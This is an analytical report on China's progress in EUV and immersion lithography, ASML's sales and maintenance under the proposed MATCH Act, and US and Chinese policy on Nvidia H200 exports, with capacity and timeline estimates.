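Langdao Silex expects to bring its source to market in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

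| Milestone | Expected date | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 | Beijing's official target |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 | People close to the project |
| A commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 | Langdao Silex |
| Chinese production of advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 | Epoch AI |
| A viable Chinese EUV machine | After about 2036 | Experts cited by Jo |

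These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a working chip comes much earlier than a machine that can run in a factory. If the prototype made its first chips in 2030 and China then took half of ASML's 13 years, volume production would start in 2036 or 2037. China could move faster than ASML because it knows the method works and has ASML parts to study. But China has to develop most of the parts itself, while ASML could rely on Zeiss and other specialist suppliers. Epoch AI's view that Chinese machines will not help SMIC before 2030 therefore seems right for EUV.

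### Chinese immersion machines

China is much further along with immersion DUV. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (The Standard, 2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had begun mass production. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Five machines is few for mass production, since ASML makes about 130 a year by James's count. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this production as a step towards limited commercial deployment.

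No chipmaker is known to be using the machines in volume. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Ahn says an earlier Chinese machine using 193 nm light drew attention a few years ago, but he has not heard of a factory using it for mass production.

Aishengna has published no specifications. If its optics match ASML's, its machines can print the same 80 nm pitch in one exposure. ASML's older NXT:1980 series can make 14 to 16 nm chips with single exposures and 7 to 10 nm chips with multi-patterning, according to Asia Times. To do the same, the Chinese machines would also have to align successive exposures about as accurately as ASML's do.

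Even a few machines could matter for AI chips. An ASML immersion machine that handles 295 wafers an hour and runs two-thirds of the time makes about 140,000 exposures a month. If an N+3 wafer needs about 100 exposures, one machine can support about 1,400 wafers a month. SMIC's estimated capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month would take only about 43 machines. The 25 machines that Aishengna plans to make by the end of 2027 could support another 35,000 wafers a month if they were as good as ASML's, or about 9,000 if they ran at a quarter of the speed.

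SMIC could also use the Chinese machines for coarser layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones. Either way, it would be able to make more wafers but not print finer lines, and it would still need etching, deposition and inspection equipment for the extra wafers.

### What ASML may sell, and the MATCH Act

ASML can still sell some immersion machines in China and maintain those already there. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would be much stricter than the current rules.

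| | Position in early December 2026 | If the MATCH Act took full effect |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | No sales to China | No change |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | Dutch licence needed, and ASML expects none | Barred throughout China |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch licence needed, with a handful of factories excluded | Barred throughout China |
| Maintenance of restricted machines already in China | ASML still provides it | US permission needed |

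The bill's sponsors introduced it in April 2026 and later narrowed it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped a blanket ban on tools for cryogenic etching but kept the countrywide ban on immersion machines. The bill also names Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, whose factories would face stricter controls.

The MATCH Act would first require American officials to negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment suppliers. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X that opposes the bill, the Senate version allows 150 days for these talks, plus one extension of up to 90 days, and the House version allows 240. If an ally had not adopted equivalent rules by then, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign machines itself. In the Senate version,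 officials would first have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would cause material harm. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the restrictions could therefore arrive between late May and late August 2027.

By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

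The Dutch government wants to stop the MATCH Act from passing, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November. The government considers export licensing a national decision and prefers to judge each case separately, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The European Commission has also called for Congress to drop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

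Japan would face the same deadline. It has required licences for 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023, but CXMT could still buy Japanese machines for its HBM lines in 2025. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does.

### Why maintenance matters more than new machines

Lithography machines need regular maintenance because their lasers and optics wear out and their stages drift. An alignment error of a nanometre or two can ruin a multi-patterned layer. ASML's engineers supply spare parts and software updates and recalibrate the machines. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months without this help, though it doesn't say who made the estimate. Yields would fall most for large dies. If poor maintenance raised the defect density by half, from 0.26 to 0.39 per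 cm², the share of defect-free 400 mm² dies would fall from 35% to 21%.

A ban on new machines would take longer to have an effect, because Chinese chipmakers have stocked up. By one estimate they own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC's advanced lines would need only about an eighth of them. CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have bought enough machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports, so a sales ban alone would probably not slow China's HBM production before about 2029.

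The original bill would have ended maintenance at the named companies' factories. Under the Senate proposal that Zhang describes, companies could apply for licences, but officials would normally refuse them. Eastland reports that the final version requires American permission for maintenance but does not ban it outright. Its effect will depend on how many requests the Commerce Department approves, and a later administration could approve more or fewer.

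Withdrawing maintenance could also help Chinese toolmakers. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein expects that ASML's machines would pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese engineers can already dismantle machines they own, but a factory has little reason to give up one that still works. But SMIC would lose output while Aishengna learned.

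### Nvidia's H200

Importing finished chips would bypass SMIC. The best chip Washington allows Nvidia to sell in China is the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026. The new policy covers chips up to a level somewhat above the H200. Sellers must show that their exports will not make American customers wait longer, and sales to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

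TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but exports from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first, where a laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% duty.

McGuire estimated in December 2025, before the rule came out, that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, even if Huawei's production grew quickly. An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so three million would equal about 3.4 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If four Chinese companies shared them equally, each would have 750,000, which McGuire noted was almost three times the size of the largest data center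 then operating. That many H200s would now be about two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2, going by Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger.

The limit in the January rule will probably keep Nvidia from selling three million H200s in China, because it would have to ship six million to American customers to do so. It sold only about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, most of them newer Blackwells.

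### Beijing's own restrictions

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing has let in few of them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Together, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei is likely to produce all year. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials also reportedly said that companies should favor Chinese chips for running models.

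Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules.

McGuire had argued that China probably refused a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, earlier as a negotiating tactic to get better ones. The stockpile in Hong Kong makes this less convincing, since Beijing did get a better chip and still held back most of the shipments. Beijing may be bargaining for Blackwells, but protecting Huawei's market is a simpler explanation.

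Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Colette Kress, who ran the company during Huang's absence in November, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 H200s, so Nvidia must have sold most of the 600,000 in other quarters or not sold them yet.

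Chinese companies may have gotten more computing power by renting chips abroad than by buying them. In November 2026 the United States barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, that equals more than a million chips, with several times the computing power of Huawei's annual output, though the true number is lower because the revenue includes networking equipment. Kress expects no effect on Nvidia's total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

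Congress may add further limits. The defense bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

### Tighter or looser rules

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that China's AI chips depend on equipment that a few allied companies control. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, considers DUV machines the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

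Opponents of the bill, including ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, say it would speed up China's development of competing technology. Chinese sales also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article. The research firm Bernstein says local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. A ban on immersion machines would affect much more than AI, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

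Supporters of looser rules on finished chips argue that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". McGuire counters that China is short of computing power, so every chip sold helps its developers catch up.

Selling AI chips to China and selling it lithography machines carry different risks. An H200 adds computing power at once, but it does nothing to improve SMIC's process and will be outdated in a few years. A lithography machine can produce chips for a decade or more, and SMIC's engineers learn from using it. A government worried mainly about China's long-term independence would restrict machines more tightly than chips, while one worried about what Chinese models could do in the next year or two would restrict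 chips more tightly.

Even if the Netherlands allowed EUV sales again, China's AI chips would not benefit for years. TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process to high volume, and SMIC has never run EUV in production. SMIC could move faster by using EUV for the most difficult layers of N+3, but it would still have to install the machines, redesign those layers and raise the yield. By contrast, the H200s in Hong Kong could be running in Chinese data centers within weeks if Beijing let them in.
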